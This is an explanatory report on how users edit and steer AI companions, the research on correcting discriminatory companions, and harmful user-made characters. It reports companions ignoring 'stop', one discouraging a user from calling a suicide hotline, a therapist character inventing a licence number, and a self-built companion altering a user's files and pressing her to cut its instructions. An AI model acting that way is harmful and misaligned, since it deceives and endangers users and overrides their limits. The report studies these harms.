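# Letting Users Edit and Steer AI Companions: Psychological Harms, Misuse and Safeguards

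## What can users change about an AI companion?

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, a romantic partner or someone to confide in. *Interpersonalized Affordances* (2026) lists Replika, Character.AI, Kindroid and Nomi.ai as chatbots built for this purpose. The advocacy group Public Citizen adds Meta's companions on Facebook and Instagram, and the animated characters that xAI offers to paying users of its Grok chatbot. Some people instead make a companion out of a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini by giving it a name and a manner of speech and returning to it repeatedly.

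General assistants belong in the definition because the relationship depends more on how people use a chatbot than on its label. Hancock, Linthicum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report that grew out of a workshop at Stanford University, call companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category" because the same attachments and risks can arise with any sufficiently capable chatbot. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) likewise finds no meaningful distinction for policy between "AI companions" and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship. The one difference that still matters is that dedicated platforms and general assistants give users rather different controls.

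### How many people use one

How many people use AI companions depends heavily on what one counts. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Four percent said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The shares were 7% and 20% among adults under 30, and 1% and 2% among those over 64 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

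A May 2026 survey found a much larger number. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* finds that 27% of US adult internet users have emotional or social interactions with AI. That group is broad and includes people who ask a chatbot how to handle a difficult colleague. Only 31% of the group consider the chatbot a friend, or about 8% of adult internet users, which is much closer to the other survey's figure.

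Figures for teenagers vary in the same way. *AI Companions* (Polgar and Ferentinos) cites a finding by the nonprofit Common Sense Media that 72% of teens have used an AI companion and 52% use one regularly. When Pew asked US teenagers about particular uses of AI, 12% said they used it for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, according to *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026). Much of the gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

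Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) reports over 16 million daily and 68 million monthly users of English-language companion apps worldwide. Lee and Joseph's *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI* reports more than 20 million monthly users for Character.AI alone. General assistants have far more users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If one in a hundred of them treated the assistant as a companion, that would be 12 million people, so any count that leaves out general assistants could miss a large part of AI companion use.

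### How a language model produces a character

A modern companion runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Before each reply, the app assembles a text for the model, usually starting with the company's instructions and the character definition, followed by stored memories about the user and the conversation so far. The character definition describes the companion's name, personality, history and manner of speech, because the character is not stored separately inside the model. The model uses the assembled text to write the character's reply, which the app then adds to the conversation. On Character.AI, according to the blog TopTut, the text can also include example dialogue, a description of the user and messages that the user has pinned.

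The resulting character or personality is the model's persona in that conversation, and it depends on both the text and the model. Replying doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, so a companion "remembers" yesterday only if the app puts information about yesterday back into the text. The model can also read only a limited amount of text at once. In a long conversation the earliest messages drop out, so a companion may lose track of what its user said three weeks ago but keep its name and biography, because the app supplies its definition every time.

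### The controls that platforms offer

Steering is anything a user does to change how a companion behaves. Most of it consists of changing the text that the model reads.

**Writing the character** is the most thorough form of steering that an ordinary app allows. The character platform Storychat asks users who create a character for a name, a one-line introduction, an opening message and a description, and tells them that the description has the biggest effect on behaviour. On Caveduck, a similar platform, creators can also write the rules by which a character's affection rises or falls, with up to five levels and a note on how the character changes at each. Many platforms also let users describe themselves. Storychat users can invent a name, age, personality and appearance for their own role, which the platform calls a "persona". In ChatGPT, users can write custom instructions about what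 the assistant should know about them and how it should respond, and these apply to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026).

**Choosing a preset personality.** The company writes several personalities and the user picks one. ChatGPT offers a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The choice applies to all of a user's chats, including existing ones. OpenAI states that it changes only the tone, not the model's abilities or safety rules. A saved memory that conflicts with the chosen style can override it. Users can also set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji and formatting to More, Default or Less, as OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes. None of these menus mentions companionship, but a user who picks Friendly and sets warmth to More makes the assistant somewhat more like a companion.

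**Regenerating or rewriting a reply.** A language model picks its words with some randomness, so the same text can lead to many different replies. In SillyTavern, an interface that users connect to a model of their choice, a "swipe" produces another version of the last reply, and an edit button lets the user reword any message (SillyTavern, *Chatting*). Whichever version the user keeps becomes part of the conversation, and the model continues from it as if the character had said it unprompted. A user who always keeps the most jealous of five replies will soon have a jealous companion without ever writing about jealousy. In March 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Character.AI had begun to cap free users' daily swipes and advertise unlimited swipes to subscribers.

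**Deleting part of a conversation.** Users can delete messages or rewind to an earlier point, and some apps let them start a second version of the story from there. Deleted messages no longer affect the companion's replies unless the app has already copied them into its memory.

**Editing memory.** Whether a saved memory carries over to new chats depends on the product. According to RoboRhythms' *Character AI Adds Chat Memories*, Character.AI gave users a 400-character field for facts a chat should remember, but users complained that it did not carry over to a new chat. ChatGPT's saved memories apply across conversations. People who want a companion to stop hurting them often use these controls and also object in the chat itself, a practice researchers call user-driven value alignment.

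**Rating replies.** When a user gives a reply a thumbs up or a star, the company records the rating, but nothing visible changes in the conversation. The company may later use these records for fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's parameters and so its behaviour in every conversation. Fine-tuning on users' ratings is called feedback training. Users cannot tell from the button whether the company uses their ratings this way.

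**Publishing a character.** Creators on Character.AI can keep a character private, share it by link or make it public, according to the software company Flowith (2026). (The platform is in bankruptcy, but *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that plans to keep it running, if a court approves.) When a character is public, strangers can talk to it as its creator set it up. On Caveduck, creators can earn money from their public characters.

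**Moving to another model.** A character's definition is only text, so a user can copy it elsewhere. Storychat lets users choose among models from different developers within the app. The character may change with the model, because different models produce different behavior from the same description.

### Companions that users build themselves

Some users go further and assemble their own companion from a general model, an external memory and a few scripts. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code, prompts and settings of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants built on the same mechanisms. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companion. All ten were women, nine described the companion as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before. The researchers did not run the software, so their findings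 on the projects cover what the code provides for, not what happens in practice.

These companions differ most from ordinary apps in that they can act when nobody has written to them. A timer, often called a heartbeat, runs the model at intervals. In the companion project pulse, the model can then explore, create something, contact the user or rest. Even if the model rests, the program saves a short note and includes it in later prompts, so the companion can tell its user about a quiet afternoon. The assistant Sentient uses similar gaps between messages to tidy up duplicate records about the user.

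How firmly a user's limits hold depends on where the user or developer has set them, such as in code or in the model's instructions. Miru, another companion, has code that checks whether the user has been active recently before it delivers a message. The assistant GAIA has only a written instruction not to repeat offers that the user has declined, and the model may fail to follow it. In a third project, dylan-heartbeat, the model must produce a specific marker to stay silent, and the program sends anything else to the user's phone. Users can't tell these arrangements apart from within a conversation. Deletion can also mislead users, because two of the projects keep outdated facts alongside the current ones, and a third permanently removes deleted records only after a waiting period.

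Users who understood how their companions worked still did not experience them as machines. One woman's companion, after a scheduled wake-up, looked up a school that she had once mentioned regretting. She knew that she had programmed the wake-up, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". Another user cut much of her system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first, because her companion had objected that it was too controlling. A third restricted her companion to read-only access, but only after it had altered files on her computer. These accounts come from ten volunteers on one social media platform, so they cannot show how common such experiences are, but they do show that a companion's output can influence the settings meant to govern it.

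AI that acts without being prompted is also becoming available to people who would never write a script. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2, 2026) extends proactive assistants to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers. OpenAI presents them as help with errands and work, but people also use ChatGPT as a companion, although OpenAI never marketed it as one.

### How far each change reaches

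| What the user does | How long the change lasts | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerates or rewrites a reply | While the reply stays in the text the model reads | This user, in this conversation |
| Deletes part of a conversation | For the rest of that conversation | This user, in this conversation |
| Edits memory | Until the next edit; on some platforms only within one chat | This user |
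| Writes a private character definition | Until the next edit | This user, in every chat with that character |
| Chooses a preset personality | Until the user picks another | This user, in all chats |
| Moves the character to another model | As long as the user stays with that model | This user |
| Builds a companion that acts unprompted | As long as the program runs | This user, and anyone the companion contacts |
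| Publishes a character | Until the creator changes or withdraws it | Everyone who talks to that character |
| Rates replies | No immediate effect; lasting if the company trains on the ratings | Potentially every user of the model |

An invented example illustrates the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Suppose a user, Ines, has written a character called Oskar, a retired ferry captain who teases everyone he likes. One evening she tells him she is nervous about a job interview, and he makes fun of her for it.

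Ines rewrites Oskar's reply to be kinder. The model's input now shows Oskar being kind about the interview, so its next replies will probably be kind too. The next day she opens a new chat, which doesn't include the rewritten reply, and Oskar makes fun of her again.

So Ines edits the definition to say that Oskar never jokes about her work. Every new chat with him now starts with that line, including strangers' chats if she has published him. The model itself has not changed, so another user's sarcastic boss character running on the same model is as sarcastic as before. If Ines removes the line, she gets the old Oskar back.

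The last change also depends on other users and the company. Ines gives a thumbs up to gentle replies and a thumbs down to mocking ones, thousands of other users do the same, and the company fine-tunes the model on the ratings. The sarcastic boss may then become milder too, although nobody has edited his definition. Ines could ask for sharper jokes in Oskar's definition and perhaps offset the effect in her own chats, but only the company can reverse it, by retraining the model or going back to an earlier version.

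## Can users correct a companion that hurts them, and at what cost?

Oskar had only teased Ines, and she needed just a few edits to make him kinder. Other companions insult users' weight, poverty or sexuality, and many of these users also try to correct the companion themselves. Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) named this practice in *User-Driven Value Alignment*. The term covers users' own attempts to identify, challenge and correct companion behaviour they find harmful.

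The researchers collected 77 complaints about discriminatory companions from seven social media platforms, including Reddit, TikTok and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. They then interviewed 20 people who had posted such complaints and had tried to correct the companion. All 20 had more than six months' experience with companions and used them for at least five hours a week. During the interviews, participants also talked to biased companions and explained what they were doing as they tried to change the companions' behavior.

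### What users object to, and how they explain it

Misogyny came up in 48 of the 77 posts and bias against LGBTQ+ people in 30. The other complaints concerned appearance, disability, race and wealth. One companion refused to listen to a user because she was "just a woman". In the middle of a story, another threw a disabled user's crutches out of the window. A third turned down a suitor for being poor, then declared its love when the user wrote that he had become a billionaire. The counts don't measure how common each prejudice is in companions, because the researchers chose posts for their detail and variety, and most of the complaints came from women.

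Interviewees explained the remarks in three ways. Seventeen saw the companion as a machine that reproduced flaws in its training data or design. All 20 also compared it to a baby that picks up bad habits and can learn better ones, and some feared that other users had corrupted it. Eleven saw it as a "cosplayer" whose prejudices belonged to the role it was playing, such as an arrogant chief executive or a playboy.

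Each of these explanations is partly right. Prejudice can come from the training data or the character definition, and what a user writes does influence the next reply. But the comparison with a baby overstates how long a lesson lasts. A child who learns not to mock people remembers it the next day, whereas a companion may have lost the lesson by the next chat. These explanations matter because they seemed to influence what people tried. Those who thought of a machine tended to edit and rate replies, those who thought of a baby tended to argue, and those who thought of an actor tended to change the part.

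### Seven ways to correct a companion

Fan and colleagues found seven strategies, which they sorted into technical, argumentative and character strategies.

| Group | What the user does | Interviewees who did it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Backtracks, regenerates or rewrites a reply | 11 | Removes or replaces the offending words in the conversation |
| Technical | Gives a low rating | 9 | Nothing in the chat; the company may train on the rating later |
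| Argumentative | Reasons with the companion or lectures it | 11 | Adds the user's reasons, and the character's answers, to the conversation |
| Argumentative | Persuades it gently | 6 | Adds calm, considerate text for the model to continue |
| Argumentative | Expresses anger | 7 | Adds a quarrel, which may end in an apology or get worse |
| Character | Edits the character's settings | 8 | Changes the description that the model reads before every reply |
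| Character | Steps out of the role, or hints | At least 4 | Adds an instruction or stage direction to the conversation |

Users found that backtracking and regenerating helped only briefly. One said that without also teaching the companion, "you will have to backtrack again next time". Deleting a remark doesn't change the character definition or the training that produced it. Rewriting the remark does a little more because it gives the model a good example to imitate, and some users wrote the companion's apology themselves.

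Ratings were the hardest strategy to judge. One interviewee thought a single low rating did little but that many might reduce offensive replies. Another gave low ratings partly to help other users. Neither could check whether the company used the ratings.

Interviewees had more faith in reasoning and gentle persuasion, which they generally thought worked best in the long term. One estimated that a companion's introduction and opening lines at first accounted for 80% of its personality and the conversation for 20%, and that months of gentle talk had reversed the proportions. The numbers are guesses, but the effect is plausible because gentle text makes up a growing share of the text the model processes. The same user reported that the companion made discriminatory remarks again when approached from a new account, so the gentle talk had evidently changed its behavior only within the original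 conversation, without changing the underlying model.

When users got angry, they sometimes received an apology and sometimes ended up arguing with the companion for hours. Stepping out of the role was quicker. Role-players write "OOC", for "out of character", in brackets to speak as themselves. Companions often replied out of character too and apologised immediately, though one user pointed out that the character's underlying bias remained. Other users hinted at the mistake, for instance by adding a stage direction in which the companion begins to realise it.

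Editing the settings seemed to help for longer. A user who added lines about politeness and respect for women saw fewer discriminatory remarks, though another warned that old remarks in the conversation could still affect new replies. If both are right, the best fix is probably to edit the settings and delete the offending remarks. Nobody in the study tested that combination, and users who are attached to a companion are often reluctant to delete their shared history.

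This evidence is all self-reported and mostly concerns short-term effects. The interviewees were also unusually persistent, because the researchers looked for people who had tried to correct a companion and posted about it. People who tried once and gave up would probably be less optimistic.

### Does a correction last?

No published experiment appears to compare the seven strategies on a companion app. In the nearest controlled test, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) sent six general chatbots 1,600 requests each to write an abuser's justification for digital abuse, such as tracking a partner's location. Four chatbots complied almost every time. ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most requests but complied with 142 and 54, respectively.

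The researchers then told the chatbots, in the same conversation, that their responses were harmful. The chatbots agreed every time. But when the researchers repeated the same requests in new conversations, ChatGPT complied with 137 of its 142 and Claude with 52 of its 54. A week later, ChatGPT complied with 140 and Claude with all 54.

This result was to be expected, because nothing from the first conversation carried over to the next. It is still a useful warning to users, since a chatbot's admission of fault can look exactly like learning. A companion app that saved the correction in its memory might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

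Lyu and colleagues also put a legal warning before each request, and all six chatbots refused almost everything. A line in a character definition is likewise present for every reply, so its effect should last longer than that of the same words said during a quarrel, although the rest of the definition may work against it.

Correction can be incomplete even within one conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a conversation about chakras in which a model had reinforced misleading ideas. The researchers added an exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticised its own replies. The internal activity that tracks whether statements are true then moved only partway back towards the correct answers. One conversation proves little about companions, but it suggests how a model could apologise convincingly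 and still be more likely to make the same mistakes than it was before the conversation.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, finds that attempts at repair, such as correcting the model directly, had productive outcomes 61.8% of the time. But those conversations came from general AI use, where the correct answer is often clear, and it is harder to tell when a companion has stopped being contemptuous.

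### What suggested replies can do

Several of the same researchers next studied what happens when users get help arguing with a companion. For *Minion* (2024), Fan, Su and colleagues first analysed 146 complaints covering controlling behaviour and neglect as well as discrimination. They then built a browser extension, also called Minion, for Character.AI and a similar platform, Talkie. A user upset by a companion clicks a help button and sees four possible replies written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One might propose a compromise, another appeal to a rule, and a third threaten to end the relationship.

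Twenty-two experienced users tried Minion for a week on 40 scenarios based on the complaints. They completed 274 tasks, used the extension 919 times and reported resolving 94% of the conflicts, all but 16. By the suggested standard, a conflict was resolved only if the companion changed its behaviour, apologised and showed respect for the user's values, and the user did not give way on those values.

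Fan and colleagues rightly do not treat the 94% as evidence that Minion works. The trial had no comparison group, so users might have settled most of the conflicts without Minion. Users also judged their own success, and they were arguing with characters the researchers had created for the study, not with companions they had talked to for many months. Language models tend to produce concessions when users persist. The trial counted only short-term results, and a concession that meets every criterion one day may be gone the next.

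Minion did give people ideas and some confidence, especially those who had found such arguments difficult. One participant said a tool like this would have helped when earlier arguments had left them exhausted. Some tactics were less attractive. One user would threaten to break up with a companion boyfriend, then become affectionate once he backed down. Another was struck by how manipulative they had become, which was nothing like their behaviour in real relationships.

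In ten of the 16 failures, the character held on to its prejudice or its wish for control, as when a rich character gloated over the poor. Even a well-written reply may not change the companion's behavior when contempt is part of its character. In three other cases, the quarrel became so intense that the model broke down, once repeating the same distressed phrases. In two, the platform blocked the companion's output just as the user was trying to settle the matter. In the last, the participant gave up because the companion had admitted to cheating and she saw no point in staying with someone like that.

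### When a companion ignores "stop"

Some users only want the companion to stop harassing them, and they can fail to achieve even that. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced sexual harassment*, examined Google Play reviews of the companion app Replika from 2017 to 2023. They used a language model to search 35,105 negative reviews for complaints of sexual harassment, checked the results by hand and kept 800.

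In 177 of the 800, the companion persisted with sexual behaviour despite the user's objections, including plain refusals such as "no" and "stop". In 85, users said the controls that should have prevented this had failed. The companion carried on after they had downvoted its messages, told it to stop or chosen a non-romantic relationship. One user had picked the "brother" setting so that the companion wouldn't flirt. Namvarpour and colleagues call this an "illusion of control".

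Of the 800 harassment complaints, 22% described a persistent disregard for the user's boundaries. Drexel University's summary of the study, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, mistakenly reports this as 22% of users. Even in the worst month, harassment complaints made up just under 3% of reviews. People whose downvotes worked had little reason to write a negative review, so the study can't show how often the controls failed. It does show that they failed, sometimes repeatedly and for paying customers.

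The reviews are also old. For part of the period they cover, Replika ran on a modified version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and a modern companion may well be better at recognizing "stop". But the trouble wasn't purely technical, because the company appeared to be selling the flirting that users were trying to stop with downvotes. In 93 of the reviews, users complained that the companion's romantic or sexual advances led to an offer of a paid subscription.

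Complaints peaked in late 2022, when Replika was introducing erotic selfies, and fell significantly after the company restricted sexual features under pressure from the press and the Italian data protection authority. Other changes may have contributed, but the timing also suggests that the company's decision reduced the behavior that users had been unable to stop by downvoting it.

### What correction costs the user

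Backtracking takes a second, but it can feel like losing part of the relationship. One interviewee in the study of discriminatory companions asked whether anyone would make a boyfriend forget several months together because of one infuriating remark. Another said starting a new chat with GPT-4 made little difference, whereas erasing conversations with a companion would destroy happy memories and a bond that had taken work to build.

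Arguing with a companion preserves the memories, but two of the 20 interviewees argued for several hours without changing the companion's behaviour. Fan and colleagues report that both suffered significant psychological harm, and one felt "mentally and physically exhausted". A third interviewee won the argument but was still indignant afterwards.

The need to correct a companion also tends to arise when the user is already upset. One interviewee turned to a companion for comfort after people had bullied her, and it mocked fat girls in much the same way. She would have had to teach it not to bully before it could comfort her. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young adults in the US, describes a milder version of this problem. Users had to work out what they needed, set boundaries, judge the replies and correct the chatbot. People who are good at managing their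 emotions will find this easier, but they may also need the support less.

A successful correction may not last. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews, mostly about companions on general assistants. When a company's update changed a companion's behaviour, people wrote new instructions or moved to another platform to get the old behaviour back. So someone who has managed to teach a companion to be considerate may have to start again after an update.

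Fan and colleagues also warn that long exposure to biased companions could make prejudice seem normal to the users correcting it, and they point to the psychological harm that content moderators often suffer. They did not measure this in their interviewees. Moderators are an imperfect comparison because they see far more harmful material, but they are paid for the work and the insults don't come from someone they think of as a partner.

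### Who should do the correcting

The best argument for user control is that users notice things that developers miss. A developer can ban slurs but is less likely to foresee a companion throwing someone's crutches out of a window. Users also differ in their values and their reasons for talking to a character, and only they know what those are. One interviewee didn't mind some prejudice in a playboy character and thought it suited him. Another, who was talking to a man from Chinese history, wasn't sure whether to teach him about gender equality. A company that removed every prejudiced line would spoil both of these stories, but allowing all such lines would fail users who came for comfort.

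The main objection to user correction is that it shifts the developer's work onto the people the product has hurt. Fan and colleagues raise this objection themselves, warning that companies could use user correction as an excuse to do less, and that users with more technical knowledge or emotional reserves would end up with better companions. The Minion researchers, who built a tool for this kind of work, argue that such tools should complement a platform's own protections and never replace them.

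The objection is very strong where the harm is serious and easy to foresee. No child should have to argue a companion out of making sexual advances, and 21 of the Replika complaints came from people who said they were minors. The objection is much weaker for tone or fiction, where a company that decided for everyone would often get it wrong.

Sometimes it is better to leave a companion than to correct it. Fan and colleagues borrow a distinction between "repair" and "refusal", and suggest that refusal may be right when a companion is crowding out human relationships or when correcting it takes more effort than it is worth. If the companion is crowding out human relationships, a successful repair could make the problem worse, because the user would have less reason to leave a kinder companion.

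Leaving a companion can be hard too. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a woman whose companion told her that she looked like an idiot and forbade her to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, he begged her to stay and talked about suicide. He was based on a book character with a mental illness, so it was fairly predictable that a model would write this for him. Reading it can still make leaving feel cruel to someone who cares about him.

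## What harmful characters do users make, and who is hurt by them?

Ines could make Oskar kinder because she had written him. On platforms where users publish their characters, people often talk to characters written by strangers, and some of these are designed to be cruel or dangerous.

### What people build

Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection of user-made characters for *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. Between April and August 2025 they gathered the definitions of 5,761,412 Character.AI characters by 337,863 creators. They started from the platform's site map, which listed about 840,000 characters, then visited each creator's page to collect that person's other public characters.

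For closer study, they picked 1,468 of the most popular English-language characters, ranked by upvotes and by messages exchanged, and another 1,000 at random. The popular characters had a median of almost 29 million interactions, compared with 796 for the random ones.

| What the definition contains | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
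| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or possessive attachment | 18% | 9% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| Danger or captivity | 10% | 10% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| A character from an existing game, show or book | 39% | 57% |

Romance is the dominant theme, and much of it involves unequal power, violence or obsession. All three were more common among the popular characters, so they probably attract users, although the platform's recommendations may also have contributed. When power is unequal, the character often has more of it than the user, for example as the user's boss, a celebrity, a school bully or a mafia leader. Of the popular characters with a stated gender, 87% were or included a male character.

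The study has no separate figure for coercion. The closest category is danger or captivity, which covers kidnappings but also scenes where the user is wounded in the snow or the character is drunk.

A definition also records only what its creator wanted, and Kieserman and colleagues did not see the conversations that followed. They read 2,078 Reddit posts about the platform, in which users complained much more often about too little sexual content than about too much. But some users described characters making sexual advances in what were meant to be wholesome family stories. One posted a screenshot of a character describing coercive sex and warned others who find such descriptions triggering. So a character with a harmless definition can still produce a harmful chat, and nobody knows how often a violent definition leads to a chat that upsets its user.

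### When is dark fiction dangerous?

One popular character, with more than 23 million interactions, is a boyfriend who yells at the user and slaps them. The argument for allowing this character is that romance novels are full of such men, and an adult who picks him knows roughly what to expect and can close the app. Dark role-play may also help some people. One Reddit user acted out situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt, and called this an important part of their recovery.

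The argument against the abusive character is that a companion's model makes up each reply, whereas a novel's text is fixed. The person reading those replies may be fourteen or may live with a violent partner. In another character definition, the abusive man hates the user until the user finds a way to make him fall in love. This old plot is a bad lesson for someone hoping that a real abuser will change.

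The case for allowing such characters seems stronger for adults who can see what they are choosing. The danger is much clearer when a character urges the user to do something harmful outside the story, when the user can't tell which parts are fiction, or when the character copies a real person without their consent.

### Characters that encourage suicide and eating disorders

*We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts how the news site Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide on Character.AI in late 2024, soon after Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son. The characters' profiles often advertised skill in "suicide prevention", but the characters drew users into role-play that romanticised suicide. When the reporters told one character that they wanted human help, it acted offended and discouraged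 them from contacting a suicide hotline.

The profiles make these characters worse than an openly dark story, such as a tragic romance, which users at least choose knowingly. Someone in crisis might pick a "suicide prevention" character because they want to stay alive. Harrison Dupré describes the company's approach to safety as deeply reactive.

Eating disorder characters are different because many of their users want the harmful behaviour. For *Character Flaws*, Graphika, a company that studies online networks, searched five character platforms for harmful characters active at the end of January 2025. It found that members of long-established eating disorder communities on X and Tumblr were making characters for one another. Some characters were "buddies" that claimed to be starving too. When an analyst mentioned a long fast, one buddy cheerfully replied that it was doing the same. Others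 were "coaches" that insulted users to stop them eating. One coach on Character.AI, with over 3,000 chats, greeted an analyst by calling them useless for failing to starve.

In the study of discriminatory companions, users worked hard to stop characters from mocking people's weight. Here the creator asked for the mockery, so the user has no reason to correct it, and the better a model follows its character definition, the more damage it will do.

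Some of these characters are harder to judge. Graphika found self-harm characters that at first talked only about their own self-harm and did not immediately encourage the user to copy them. People in these communities often say they joined to feel less alone, and a character that admits to the same struggle might help with that. But a person in recovery can also say what helped them, while many of these characters respond to harmful behaviour with approval and could easily go from keeping the user company to encouraging self-harm.

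Graphika's chat counts show that people used the characters but don't measure whether anyone became more ill. The most serious recent claims come from a lawsuit in which Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The conversations date from 2025, and some allegedly involved children (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Character.AI has since added safety measures, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026. However, removing characters from one platform doesn't stop users from finding similar "coaching" elsewhere, as Graphika's analysts easily got it from general-purpose chatbots.

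### Sexualised minors

Graphika found more than 10,000 characters that presented as sexualised minors or offered sexual role-play involving them. Nearly all were on one platform, Chub AI, where 7,140 were labelled as sexualised girls and about 4,000 as underage characters in abuse scenarios. The analysts found over 100 more on the other four platforms. They did not talk to any of these characters, so the counts are based on labels and descriptions. One scenario about grooming had 109,000 chats.

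The creators mostly gather on anonymous forums and chat servers where people trade advice on erotic characters, and some take requests from users who can't build their own. On Reddit, some members thought sexualised minors went too far, and members widely agreed that people under 18 should stay off adult platforms, but few contributors on the message board 4chan seemed concerned.

The usual defence, that no child takes part in a text conversation between an adult and a model, fails when the character copies a real child. Graphika found a teenage version of a living actress. In 2026, *The Partner Who Cannot Refuse*, by the nonprofit Diverting Hate, reported 16 Character.AI search results impersonating a 16-year-old actress. Creators had built at least two of them for romance.

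When the character is an invented child, the concern is what the user might do next. Graphika warns, based on its earlier research, that such role-play can lead users to illegal material, including images of child abuse. Kieserman and colleagues worry that adults could rehearse exploitation under the guise of fiction. Neither followed users to find out how often this happens. Platforms still have good reason to ban these characters without waiting for that evidence, because the possible harm is grave and legitimate fiction would lose little.

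A ban on every teenage character could also remove harmless ones. Only 23% of the popular Character.AI characters had a stated age, and 21% of those included someone aged 13 to 17, or about 5% of all popular characters. Many of them could be classmates written by teenagers, who were allowed on the platform at the time, though the same character becomes a problem if an adult makes her flirt.

Sometimes the user is a child talking to an adult character. OECD's *Character.AI Chatbots Engage in Harmful Interactions with Teens* (2025) records press reports that characters, including some modelled on celebrities, groomed and manipulated teenagers. The argument that fiction is victimless doesn't apply here, because a real child reads the messages.

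Platforms have responded unevenly. Kieserman and colleagues reported to Character.AI a character whose description was "pedophile", and it was still online several months later. Character.AI has since restricted minors' access to open-ended chat, but in October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that its limits for minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (filing summarised in Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). Chub AI withdrew from Australia when the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned it about protecting children. The withdrawal kept Australian children off the service but did not address the harmful characters.

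### Extremists and mass killers

Characters based on extremists are rare. Graphika found some on all five platforms, but no more than 50 on any one, among tens or hundreds of thousands of user-made characters. Its analysts searched for a sample of keywords, so they probably missed some. They found six characters based on Adolf Hitler, several based on perpetrators of school shootings, and about a dozen racist caricatures that were apparently there for users to abuse.

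The creators' motives varied. Characters that repeated extremist ideology seemed to come from individuals acting alone. Most of the mass-shooter characters came from an existing fandom devoted to serial killers and mass murderers, and their creators seemed to want romance or sex, with the murders as a backstory. One creator's page offered a set of characters based on real shooters and serial killers, with tags that suggested sexual role-play.

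A Hitler character isn't necessarily propaganda. A student might want to question him, and novelists and filmmakers have portrayed him many times. But a character who stays in role will defend himself, and a creator can make him charming. Graphika plausibly argues that such characters can influence how users see real violence, but it does not link any of them to an attack.

The clearest harm is to people who never use the app. At least three characters impersonated George Floyd, whose murder by a police officer in 2020 led to worldwide protests, and described him in dehumanising terms. Users left abusive comments beneath one of them. That page could hurt his family, and other Black people who came across it, even if they never messaged the character.

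### False doctors and therapists

The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" in 2026 and chose a character called Emilie, whose listing read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When the investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired, Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. She told him that deciding whether medication could help was within her remit as a doctor, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave him a false licence number.

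Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April. The state accuses the company of practising medicine unlawfully and wants a court to order it to stop, so the state does not need to show that the character injured anyone.

Doctor characters on other services also give false licence numbers. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, identified ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots and got a false Pennsylvania licence number from five, including Replika, Kindroid and Nomi.AI. Some of the characters were ready-made, and White wrote others himself. A creator need not intend any deception, because a fictional doctor would have a licence and a model continuing the story can invent one.

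These characters may help some users. One Reddit user in the Character.AI study found characters more empathetic and open-minded than real professionals. Many people surely understand that Emilie is a role, just as a mafia boss is. But people go to a doctor for advice they will act on. A user who sincerely asks "Are you licensed?" wants to know whether to trust that advice, and the model may treat the question as part of the role-play. A therapist character could drop the role to answer that one question truthfully and still keep most of its value.

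### Copies of real people

In October 2024 Drew Crecente got an automatic alert about his daughter Jennifer Ann, whom an ex-boyfriend had murdered in 2006, when she was in her last year of high school. Someone had made a Character.AI character with her name. Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that her father had never consented. He did not recognise the creator's username, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI. He emailed the company at once, and his brother wrote about the character on X, where Character.AI replied that it was deleting it.

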